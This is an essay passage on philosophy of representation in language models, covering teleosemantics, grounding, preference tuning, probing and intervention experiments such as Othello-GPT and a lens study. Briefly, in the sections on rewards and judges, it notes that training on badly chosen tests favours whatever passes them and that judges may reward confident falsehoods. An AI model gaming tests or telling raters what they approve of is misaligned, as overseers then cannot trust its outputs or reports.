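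Even if training gives a state a function, the function may have nothing to do with the world outside the text. The clearest case is Word2Vec, a method that Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues published in 2013. It gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding. In one version, the program estimates whether the second word in a pair occurred near the first in a real text. Some pairs are genuine, and the program creates others by picking words at random. To make its estimate, it multiplies each number in one word's list by the matching number in the other's, adds the results and turns the total into a probability with the formula above.

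If each list had only one number, training on a genuine pair could be the same step we just worked through. If the number for "drank" is fixed at 1 and the number for "cat" starts at 0, the program first gives a probability of 0.5 that "drank" occurred near "cat". After one step, the number for "cat" is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar lists.

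The philosopher Fintan Mallory has applied teleosemantics to Word2Vec as a first step towards applying it to larger language models. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* describes the general idea of teleosemantics as being that states represent how things stand because mechanisms have evolved to produce and use them reliably. In Word2Vec, training produces a list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, and another part of the program uses these lists to predict which words occur together. On Mallory's analysis, an embedding represents facts about the contexts in which people use a word, so the embedding for "cat" is about the word rather than about cats.

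We can check this as Sterelny did with frogs, by asking what training would have produced in other circumstances. The list for "cat" would be the same if cats had never drunk milk but people had written the same sentences, but it would be different if cats had behaved as they do and everyone had written that they drank gravel. Training therefore favoured the list for matching the text.

The list does carry some information about cats, since people write that cats drink milk mostly because cats do. But a frog benefits only if there is a real fly in front of it, whatever the pattern on its retina. Word2Vec's success depends only on the text, so we have less reason to think the list represents cats rather than the text.

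### Grounding words in the world

A chatbot goes through more kinds of training than Word2Vec. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that some language models have states that are about things outside language. They revised the argument substantially before publishing the final version in February 2026. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks, which calculate with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

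Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller to show why people doubt that a language model's words have any meaning of their own. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts it and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller thought it would fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the people reading them.

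Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the senses or movement | "Football" and the feeling of kicking a ball |
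| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program looking up a patient's symptoms |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Each of the other kinds connects one representation with another, which leaves open how the second one is about anything. In Harnad's proposal, for example, if the word "horse" gets its meaning from a stored visual pattern, we still need to know what makes the pattern represent horses. They allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may be only their role in reasoning.

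The 2023 version illustrated this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. If engineers fitted millions of people with the implant at birth and trained a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings, the network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so its sensorimotor grounding would be as good as possible. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say it would have no more direct contact with footballs than a language model has, since both systems predict the next part of a record that people have left.

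In their view, a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think the information is easy to find. People write about the world, so their texts carry information about it, and a model trained on those texts picks some of it up indirectly. Most people also know about enriched uranium only indirectly, and they can still think about it. This is close to Sterelny's account of borrowing, with the model added to the chain of borrowers.

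The function is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next fragment of text, from ultimate functions that it might fulfil by predicting, such as describing the world accurately. This brings back the "vertical" problem of choosing one result from a series as the function. Papineau usually chooses only the most immediate result. By that rule, the function of a model's states would be to help predict text, and they would be about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument therefore works only if training favours accuracy in a way that good prediction doesn't already explain.

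### Preference tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on preference tuning, a kind of fine-tuning in which people compare pairs of answers. In one method, engineers use the comparisons to train a second network to predict people's ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. In another, direct preference optimization, they adjust the model directly to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simplified case in which the people comparing answers care only about accuracy.

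Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60 per cent and "Canberra" 40 per cent. The judges prefer "Canberra". Direct preference optimization measures how far the odds have moved towards the preferred answer. At first they haven't moved, so the calculation starts from 0.5, as it did for our one-weight network. If a single number controlled the odds, one step with the simplest settings would multiply them by about 1.65 and raise "Canberra" to about 52 per cent. Later steps would be smaller, which helps to stop the model changing too much.

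"Sydney" might still be the more likely word in ordinary text. If so, the judges' preference for accurate answers, rather than good prediction, explains why the model now favors "Canberra". Some internal states survive this training because they help produce accurate answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives them the function of carrying information about the world. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, since a state can fail to perform its function and still have it, just as a damaged gland can.

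They think other common standards have a similar effect, since whether advice is helpful or harmful depends on what happens when someone follows it. But the argument covers only the subjects on which the engineers trained the model for accuracy. A few thousand comparisons about geography would not give a function to the model's states about cooking, unless the model used the same states for both.

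Grindrod objected that fine-tuning makes only a small difference to what a model can do. Most of its abilities come from pre-training, so it would be odd if such a minor procedure determined whether the model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate matters, and that many simple animals have states with content. That seems right, but it has a surprising consequence. A model that had only been pre-trained could, by an extraordinary coincidence, end up with the same weights as a fully trained one. The two models would always give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the states that got their content from preference tuning in the fully trained model would lack it in the other.

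### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Possible descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences.

For example, suppose every story in a collection describes ten lamps that start switched off, and every sentence reports that somebody has pressed one lamp's switch. There are 10^20 possible stories of twenty sentences, but only 1,024 combinations of lamps on and off. After twenty sentences, the network has to complete the sentence "The third lamp is now…". It could never memorize all the stories, but it would get the right word every time if some internal state recorded which lamps were on. Training would tend to preserve such a state. Similarly, experimenters have found that a network trained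 only on records of moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the pieces on the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière find the argument most plausible for games and other domains with strict rules. What it shows about ordinary text is less clear. The test we applied to Word2Vec gives the same result for the lamps, because training would have produced the same state if the stories had described lamps that never existed. We could say that the state represents lamps in the story, much as a reader's thoughts can be about Anna Karenina. But then it isn't obvious that a state produced by training on true stories is about real lamps. Part of this difficulty doesn't arise for Othello, because a legal series of moves fully determines where the pieces are.

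They add that a model may acquire temporary functions while producing a reply, without any change to its weights. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a few colour words with the numbers that computers use to display those colours, and it then gave suitable numbers for other colour words. Some researchers think networks handle such examples by carrying out something like a training process as they run. If so, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, this process could favour states that fit the facts about colour. This seems the weakest part of their case, because the states disappear when the reply is finished, and it is hard to see what their earlier success could have preserved.

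### Facts or beliefs about them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also uses teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It holds that a pre-trained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe, as expressed in their texts and ratings.

The claim about pre-training matches Mallory's analysis of Word2Vec. Judges can only reward the answers they *think* are accurate, which supports the claim about fine-tuning, though that claim is more surprising because accurate answers seem to depend on the facts. Suppose the judges are right about 95 of 100 questions and give a model one point for each answer they agree with. A model whose answers followed the facts would get 95 points, and one whose answers followed the judges' beliefs would get 100,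 so training favours the judges' beliefs where they differ from the facts.

The small bird's alarm represented hawks because it benefited the bird only when there was a hawk. By the same reasoning, the model's states represent what the judges believe, because the model benefits only when the judges agree with it. We could even say they represent what the judges will approve of, since a judge may prefer a false answer given confidently to a true one given hesitantly.

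Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that engineers use judges because judges are mostly right. If the engineers found out about the five mistakes, they would correct the ratings, so over a longer period what survives depends on the facts. This is a fair point, but it makes what the states represent depend on how much of the process we include. Relative to one round of tuning, they represent the judges' beliefs, and relative to the company's wider effort to produce accurate models, they represent the facts. Papineau said much the same about a frog's signal, which could represent different things relative to different systems. The gap between belief and fact would narrow if the judges looked up each answer, or if the engineers replaced them with an automatic test.

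Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, offers a third answer, that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. He is asking what the whole model represents for its users, as one might ask about a climate model, so his answer doesn't directly conflict with the other two. But it also means that the model relates to the world through people's standards rather than through the facts.

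*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system needn't represent the world to understand things. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states about the world isn't enough for understanding. These claims can both be right, and if they are, finding out whether a language model's states are about the world wouldn't settle whether it understands anything.

### Selection for good language

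Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises a deeper objection. (His article replies to the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* and appeared in 2026, in a journal issue dated 2023.) He accepts that gradient descent is real selection, but argues that it selects language models for producing suitable language. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world that shapes the frog is also the world its states are about. A language model in training receives only a score for a piece of text, even though the judges care about facts.

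Cojocariu thinks teleosemantics worked well for animals because three things always went together: selection acted through the animal's contact with its surroundings, the standard of success came from the animal's own life, and the animal's task was to survive. Language models differ on all three. Selection acts on them through text, their standard of success comes from the judges, and their task is to produce language. He concludes that a model's connection with the world derives from that of the judges.

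The point about judges doesn't seem decisive. An experimenter can teach a pigeon to peck only at photographs that contain trees, and the experimenter decides what counts as a tree. The pigeon's states can still have the function of picking out those photographs, and the content doesn't belong to the experimenter. A learned state also doesn't always have to help its owner survive, since a rat can learn to press a lever for a taste of sweetener that doesn't feed it.

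The pigeon does see the photographs, however, which strengthens the point about contact. A fly controls the frog's detector from moment to moment, and the detector stops responding when the fly is gone. But fire affected a language model only through people who saw fires and wrote about them. Cojocariu compares the model's states to a computer-generated picture of a cat, which can look exactly like a photograph although no cat was ever in front of a camera.

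He also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Life there soon changes how they use words such as "heavy" and "outside", but the model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air. He says the model tracks texts about Earth and will change only when engineers train it on texts from Mars.

But this doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. Cojocariu calls the model a map of Earth carried to Mars, and a map of Earth is still about Earth. People's beliefs go out of date in the same way. A sailor who has been at sea for months may believe that a king is alive when he has died, and that false belief is still about the king. If the advice about fresh air is a mistake about what is outside, the model's states must have some content that can be mistaken. Cojocariu could answer that the advice is only bad for the settlers, in the way that an old timetable is bad for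 travellers, and that the settlers supply the meaning.

A disagreement about borrowing underlies this. Someone who reads about uranium has already seen and handled other metals, and can use what she knows about them. Cojocariu thinks a child connects with cats by meeting them, before learning the word "cat", and that language can only be added to such connections. On his view, a system that starts with language can't work back to the experience. Devitt thinks a person can borrow a name while knowing very little about what it refers to. But his borrowers are people, who already have other thoughts about the world, so his view doesn't settle whether a system could borrow everything.

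Cojocariu thinks grounding is something living things achieve through experience, and he accepts that, on this view, no test of a model's answers could reveal it. He thinks teleosemantics describes creatures that are already connected with the world but doesn't explain the connection, so he isn't offering a stricter version of the theory. He would presumably have a similar complaint about Papineau's account of people.

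### Where the arguments part

The disagreement is easier to see if we set out the case for language models in steps:

1. Training gives some of a model's internal states functions.
2. For some of these states, the function is to carry information about the world, and not only about texts or people's opinions.
3. A state that carries information about the world, and has the function of doing so, is about the world, even if the model's only contact with the world is through text.

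Coelho Mollo and Millière accept all three. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies the second but seems to accept something like the first, since it says the states represent word patterns and, after fine-tuning, beliefs. Cojocariu accepts the first and denies the second, because he thinks training selects for good language. He would also deny the third, since in his view no amount of selection through text can replace an encounter with the thing itself.

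Evidence could help with the second step. Researchers could look for questions the judges got wrong and check whether a model's internal states matched the judges' answers or the facts. It is much less clear how evidence could help with the third step, which depends on what we think a theory of content should explain.

A reader commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière raised another doubt about the third step. Engineers adjust an automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, until its internal states guide it successfully. Do those states represent anything? Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that they do, in a very simple way, because they already say that cells in the visual system represent edges without understanding them. But the more of these simple devices we count as having states with content, the less we learn about a language model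 by finding that it has them too.

### Eyes, limbs and rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Training on text may be enough without them, and a system can have them without having had the right kind of training.

CLIP, for example, is a network trained to match photographs with their captions. Training rewards it only for correct matches, so its states have no clear function beyond matching. SayCan is a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions that the robot can carry out. The engineers didn't adjust the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so the model's states gained no new functions from the robot's movements.

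Game-playing programs can be trained differently. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself. Its only feedback was whether it won, lost or drew. If an internal state helped it notice an exposed king, training favoured that state because it led to wins, and those wins depended on where the pieces were. No human judge had to recognize the danger, and AlphaZero could end up with states that no player has a word for. Although the board exists only inside a computer, the program's success depends on that board, not on what anyone has written about chess.

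Engineers now train language models in a similar way when they reward them for code that passes its tests. Whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the judges' beliefs no longer matter to the argument. But the tests may be badly chosen, and then training will favour whatever passes them. This kind of training is a better example for Coelho Mollo and Millière than preference tuning, at least for states that are about what programs do, but we learn little from it about states that are supposed to be about horses or uranium.

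Success can depend on a wider range of things when a model controls a robot. Vision-language-action models, such as RT-2, OpenVLA, Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, use a single network to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The network usually includes a language model, so it may inherit any content that the language model's states had, and also gain new functions from training on physical tasks. If a state carries information about where a cup is, and training preserves that state because it leads the robot to pick up the cup, then it has much the same kind of history as the frog's state.

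However, this depends on how the engineers train the robot. Often they record people guiding a robot through a task and train the network to reproduce the recorded movements. The loss measures how closely the network's movements match the record, so a network could be penalized for picking up the cup in a different way. The record plays the same role as text does for a language model. People chose movements that worked, and the network copies them. If the engineers instead let the robot try for itself and reward it when the cup is in its hand, its success in training depends on what happens to the cup.

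Robots with the same body can therefore have either kind of history. A robot trained by reward also meets most of Cojocariu's requirements for contact, since the cup affects its camera from moment to moment and a missed grasp reduces its reward. But it has no life of its own to preserve, and he would say it has no experience of cups. Papineau's theory requires neither, so on Papineau's account the case for having states about physical objects is stronger for the robot than for a text-only model.

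## What experiments show about states inside language models

A robot could have the right training history for states about cups and still contain no such state. Experiments can help determine whether a robot or a language model contains states of this kind. Researchers who study networks have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them while it runs.

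### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact about the input from a network's activation vectors. For example, to find out whether a model's vectors carry information about which cities are in Europe, we could run the model on the names of several thousand cities and record the vector that one layer computes for each. We would train the probe on most of these vectors, without changing the model's weights, and test it on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.

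The score depends on the probe and the examples as well as on the network, as the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. A probe that has learned to multiply can get 12 from a vector containing the numbers 3 and 4, even if the network never multiplies anything. A linear probe can't do this, so its success is better evidence that the network itself worked out the answer. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), also finds that simpler probes are often easier to interpret. *DirectProbe* (2021) objects that the score also depends on the training method and the probe's starting weights, and recommends measuring how far apart the vectors for different answers lie. Another common precaution is to try the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does just as well there, the score is not evidence of what the network learned.

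Even a perfect probe shows only that a model's internal states contain the information, not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a man's age from his skin, though nothing in his body uses his skin to track his age.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Experimenters change a vector while the network runs, perhaps replacing the pattern for a European city with the pattern for an Asian one, and watch the output. If the model's output now gives yen as the local currency, the pattern affects its answers about money. If the output stays the same, the pattern may still matter, because another part of the network may carry the same information. Experimenters also need to check that they haven't changed the output simply by disrupting the network, since the new vector may be one that the network would never compute by itself.

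In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these methods into a test for representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* she proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activation represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can get the property wrong.

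A probe tests whether a state carries information, and an intervention tests whether the system uses it, because the system should do its task worse if we remove or scramble information it relies on. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions very like these two but drops the third, that something would make the state false, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. A false state needn't lead to failure. A driver who mixes up left and right can arrive safely because she also has a false belief about where to turn. But this doesn't show that a state could be a representation if nothing would make it false. Smoke meets the first two conditions, since it carries information about fire and a forester uses it, but it is never mistaken.

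### A board that the network never saw

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and when one player traps a line of the other's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "D3", from 20 million randomly generated games, with no statement of the rules and no description of the board.

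After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. It hadn't just memorized games, because when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the network still chose an illegal move in only 0.02 per cent of positions from such games.

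They then trained probes to read from the network's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. A probe of the same kind on an untrained network was wrong about 26.2 per cent. (Guessing at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time, but even random weights pass on some information about which moves came before.)

To test whether the network used the board state that the probe detected, Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the vectors until the probe read the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no real game could produce, with 0.06 mistakes compared with 2.59, so the network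 can't have been recalling positions from its training.

The successful probe was nonlinear. Linear probes were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, which left some doubt about whether the network or the probe was working out the board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg soon removed most of this doubt by training a linear probe to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. This probe got over 99 per cent of squares right in the later layers. It makes sense that the network would represent the board from the mover's side, because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. The result also shows that experimenters can easily test for the wrong content.

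In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the work with seven kinds of language model and found that the models learned similar features of the board. But in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also from 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model further so that it would output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, though the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the right one. Its earlier training had rewarded it only for predicting moves. Perhaps its states are less about where the discs are than about what a player can do next, which would raise a dispute like the one over frogs and flies.

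### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something like a map in Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta had already trained on ordinary text, which lacks Othello's strict rules. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works of art and news headlines, and trained linear probes to read off each one's latitude and longitude or date.

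Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the probes scored about 0.91 on places around the world, 0.86 on places in the United States and 0.46 on places in New York City. The probes did worse on a country when Gurnee and Tegmark left all its places out of the training data. They tended to put the missing places in the right direction but at the wrong spot. This suggests that the layout came from the model, while the probe had partly memorized how to convert it into degrees.

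Chen and colleagues (2023) also changed the vectors inside models, as Williams (2025) describes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* They moved the vector for a city, such as Tokyo, closer to or further from the one that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates, then asked which country the city was in. Moving the vectors away made the answers much worse, and moving them closer made the answers slightly better, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance. So at least some of the information that these probes detect affects the models' answers.

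### Steps that a model doesn't write down

The most detailed evidence about use comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

The Jacobian lens finds a direction in activation space for each word in the model's vocabulary. It calculates how a slight change to a vector in the middle of the network would affect the model's chance of producing the word, immediately or later in the text, and averages the result over a thousand passages. If a vector extends a long way in the direction for "spider", the model will tend to produce "spider" if a suitable context comes up.

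In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The experimenters then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vectors. A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, would now have 1 and 5, and the rest of it would stay the same. The model then answered "6". On 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps changed the answer to fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

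Exchanging the directions for animals worked about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the directions for numbers. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues separated the information a probe can read from the information the model uses. For each of 90 questions, they averaged the vectors from different prompts that implied the unspoken step, which gave them the pattern for that step without using the lens. They then split the pattern into a part that could be built from the lens directions, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, and the rest.

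| What the experimenters exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens direction | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged pattern | 61% |
| The rest of the pattern | 28% |
| The rest, while keeping the lens part fixed | 6% |

What the averaging had picked up therefore affected the answer mainly through the small part that the lens could find.

The same information can also matter for one task and not another. The experimenters gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its vectors. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used some other information about the language. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in both cases, so reading the vectors with the lens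 alone would not have revealed this difference.

The model could use one concept for several purposes, much as Sterelny requires of belief-like states. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the experimenters doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them. The lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single item, and its inventors call it an imperfect tool.

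Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states with the small part of our brain activity that we can describe and use deliberately. The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache report that the work was still changing when they reviewed it, partly in response to their questions. The work therefore had some outside scrutiny, but Anthropic was studying its own models, and independent groups will need to repeat the main results on other models.

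These experiments are strong evidence that models use the states, but weaker evidence about what the states represent. The lens identifies a state by the word it makes the model likely to output, so the state could be about spiders or about the word "spider". Replacing it with the "ant" state would make the model output "6" either way, because people usually write that ants have six legs.

### The rat's map

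Another approach to the question starts with the relations among states. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the arrangement of the vectors resembled the arrangement of the cities, though no single vector resembled a city. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. It exists when we can pair internal states with things in the world so that a certain relation holds between two states if and only if some other relation holds between the things paired with them.

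Shea illustrates this with place cells in rats' brains, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. As a rat explores, the cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another, so the links between cells correspond to distances on the ground, even though the cells aren't laid out in the brain like a map. When the rat rests, the cells often fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. Before it sets off for food, they may fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take. Shea suggests, as a simplification, that the rat's brain runs through several such sequences and picks the shortest.

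Correspondences are extremely easy to find if we can choose any pairing and any relations. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, in London, already corresponded to the mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed them. So he also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation between its states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's tasks. If the correspondence helps explain how the system succeeds at those tasks, the system exploits it, and the states represent the relation in the world.

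The alarm calls of vervet monkeys fail this test. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches the predators' relative heights. But a monkey responds to each call without comparing it with the others, so the relation among the calls represents nothing, even though each call represents a predator.

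### Three cities

An invented example shows how a network could exploit a correspondence. Suppose city B is 300 kilometres from city A, city C is 400 kilometres from A, and B and C are 500 kilometres apart. The network computes the vectors (0, 0) for A, (3, 0) for B and (0, 4) for C. The distances between these vectors are 3, 4 and 5, which match the distances between the cities at one unit per hundred kilometres.

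We ask the network which city is nearer to A. It computes the distances from A's vector to the other two, compares them, and outputs "B" because 3 is less than 4. We can then change the vectors and ask again.

| Change to the vectors | A to B | A to C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | B |
| Move B to (6, 0) | 6 | 4 | C |
| Add 10 to every number | 3 | 4 | B |

Moving B's vector breaks the correspondence, and the network gets the answer wrong. Adding 10 to every number changes all three vectors but not the distances between them, so the answer stays the same. These results are good evidence that the network uses the relations between the vectors. A different network might have the same three vectors but answer from a stored sentence, "B is the nearest city to A". A probe could read the same map from both networks, but moving B's vector would not change the second network's answer.

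But suppose train tickets cost £30 from A to B, £40 from A to C and £50 from B to C. The vectors then correspond to the prices just as closely as to the distances. Shea answers that the network succeeds at our question because of the distances rather than the prices, since we asked which city was nearer.

### What counts as success for a text model

Williams applies this account to language models that only receive and produce text. He argues that a correspondence between a model's states and the world isn't enough to give those states content. People mention some cities together more often than others, and this pattern in text partly matches the map. A model could therefore exploit a correspondence with the text and match the map only as a side effect. Abdou and colleagues (2021), for example, found a modest but statistically significant correspondence between the vectors for colour words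 and how similar the colours look to people. The way people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy" might alone explain this correspondence.

So Williams asks two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the relations between a model's vectors. He finds some evidence for this in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) of how models name capital cities. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding it didn't always change the final answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. But the result suggests that a model can use a constant step from country to capital, much as our network uses distances. The Anthropic team's exchanges show that a model uses individual states, but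 not whether it uses the relations between them.

Williams's second question is whether the model's success depends on a match with the world, and the answer depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. The answer "Warsaw" would then fail if the task were to name the capital, but still succeed if the task were to produce the most probable next word. Like Shea, Williams identifies a model's task from the training that stabilized its behaviour, and concludes that models trained only to predict text have the task of producing probable words, while models fine-tuned on people's judgements of accuracy can have tasks like naming the capital.

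A model trained only on prediction could still have states about the world. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from an accurate map and then introduce mistakes. Success would mean matching the text, but the map would help explain how the model did it.

Williams proposes to decide such cases with an experiment on a subject where the text and the world differ. For example, he suggests that people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. The experimenters would push a model's vectors towards the true arrangement, then separately towards the arrangement in the text, and see which improved its performance more. They would have to judge a model trained only on prediction by whether it produces probable text, and a model fine-tuned for accuracy by whether its answers are true.

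Chen and colleagues came close to doing this, but Williams points out two gaps. They judged their models by whether the answers were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text. They also tested the correspondence with the map but not rival correspondences. He therefore concludes that working only with text doesn't prevent a model from exploiting a correspondence with the world, but that nobody has yet shown that a model does so.

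I think the proposed test is the right one for Shea's theory, but someone who believes that content requires contact with the thing itself would not accept its result.

### Similar arrangements, different properties

Some researchers take similarities between different models as further evidence that they represent reality. According to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, larger and better models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they are all approximating the same world. Researchers usually measure this similarity by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another.

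Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar arrangements don't determine what any state is about. Suppose one network arranges cities by latitude and another by average temperature. Both will put Rome between Oslo and Singapore, so they look alike on these three cities. But Quito is almost on the equator and, because of its altitude, about as cool over the year as Rome. The first network will therefore put Quito near Singapore, and the second will put it near Rome. Two models can share much of their geometry while being sensitive to different properties, and we can discover the difference only by choosing inputs for which those properties would produce different arrangements.

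The similarity between models may also be smaller than it seemed. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, though some similarity in which inputs are close neighbours remained. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect one kind of vehicle or one format throughout a network. Some parts of a model might work like a map and others more like a list of words, so evidence about one part needn't apply to another.

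### Content as the theorist's gloss

Perhaps there is no further fact about what these states represent. The philosopher Frances Egan (*Deflating Mental Representation*, 2025) thinks a computational theory explains a system by the mathematical function it computes and the steps it takes to compute it. She calls the content we attribute to the system's states a "gloss", which theorists add to show how the computation helps the system do something we care about, such as see or find its way.

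Marr's account of vision fits this description well. We say that the subtractions in his account find edges because we want to understand how animals see objects. On Egan's view, how we describe them depends partly on our purposes, so the animal's brain or history needn't determine one correct answer.

Her view also fits much of the work on language models. What happened when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" can be described completely in terms of vectors and weights, and the words are labels that help people follow it. Nanda's change from "black or white" to "mine or theirs" made the Othello network much easier to describe without changing anything inside it.

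But if the labels were only convenient, they shouldn't predict new results so well. Once we call a direction "China", we expect adding it to produce "Beijing" in answer to one question and "Asia" in answer to another, and it often does. We wouldn't have expected this from a list of numbers. Egan can reply that a good gloss should be useful in this way, and that someone who knew all the weights could have predicted the results without it. Papineau would say that such a prediction leaves out why the answers are *right*, which is what he thinks content explains. The experiments don't settle this dispute, because both sides expect the same outputs.

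### Use and error

Of Harding's three criteria, information has the strongest evidence. The evidence for use is also good, at least for particular states in particular tasks. Othello-GPT's predictions follow changes to its internal board very closely, and the 2026 experiments include careful controls. But the passages in Spanish show that we can't assume a state is used just because a similar one is.

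Error is harder to establish. An intervention can produce what looks like a false state. After the exchange, the question is still about an animal that spins webs, but the model answers as if the animal were an ant. This seems to meet Harding's third criterion. Yet we can call the state false only if it still means *ant* when it is caused by a question about spiders and the experimenters' interference. Someone who thought that a state means whatever causes it would deny that it does, for the same reason that they would deny that Joan was mistaken about the fox. The experiment shows what the state does, but we need a theory of content, such as Papineau's or Shea's, to say that it is doing it in the wrong circumstances.

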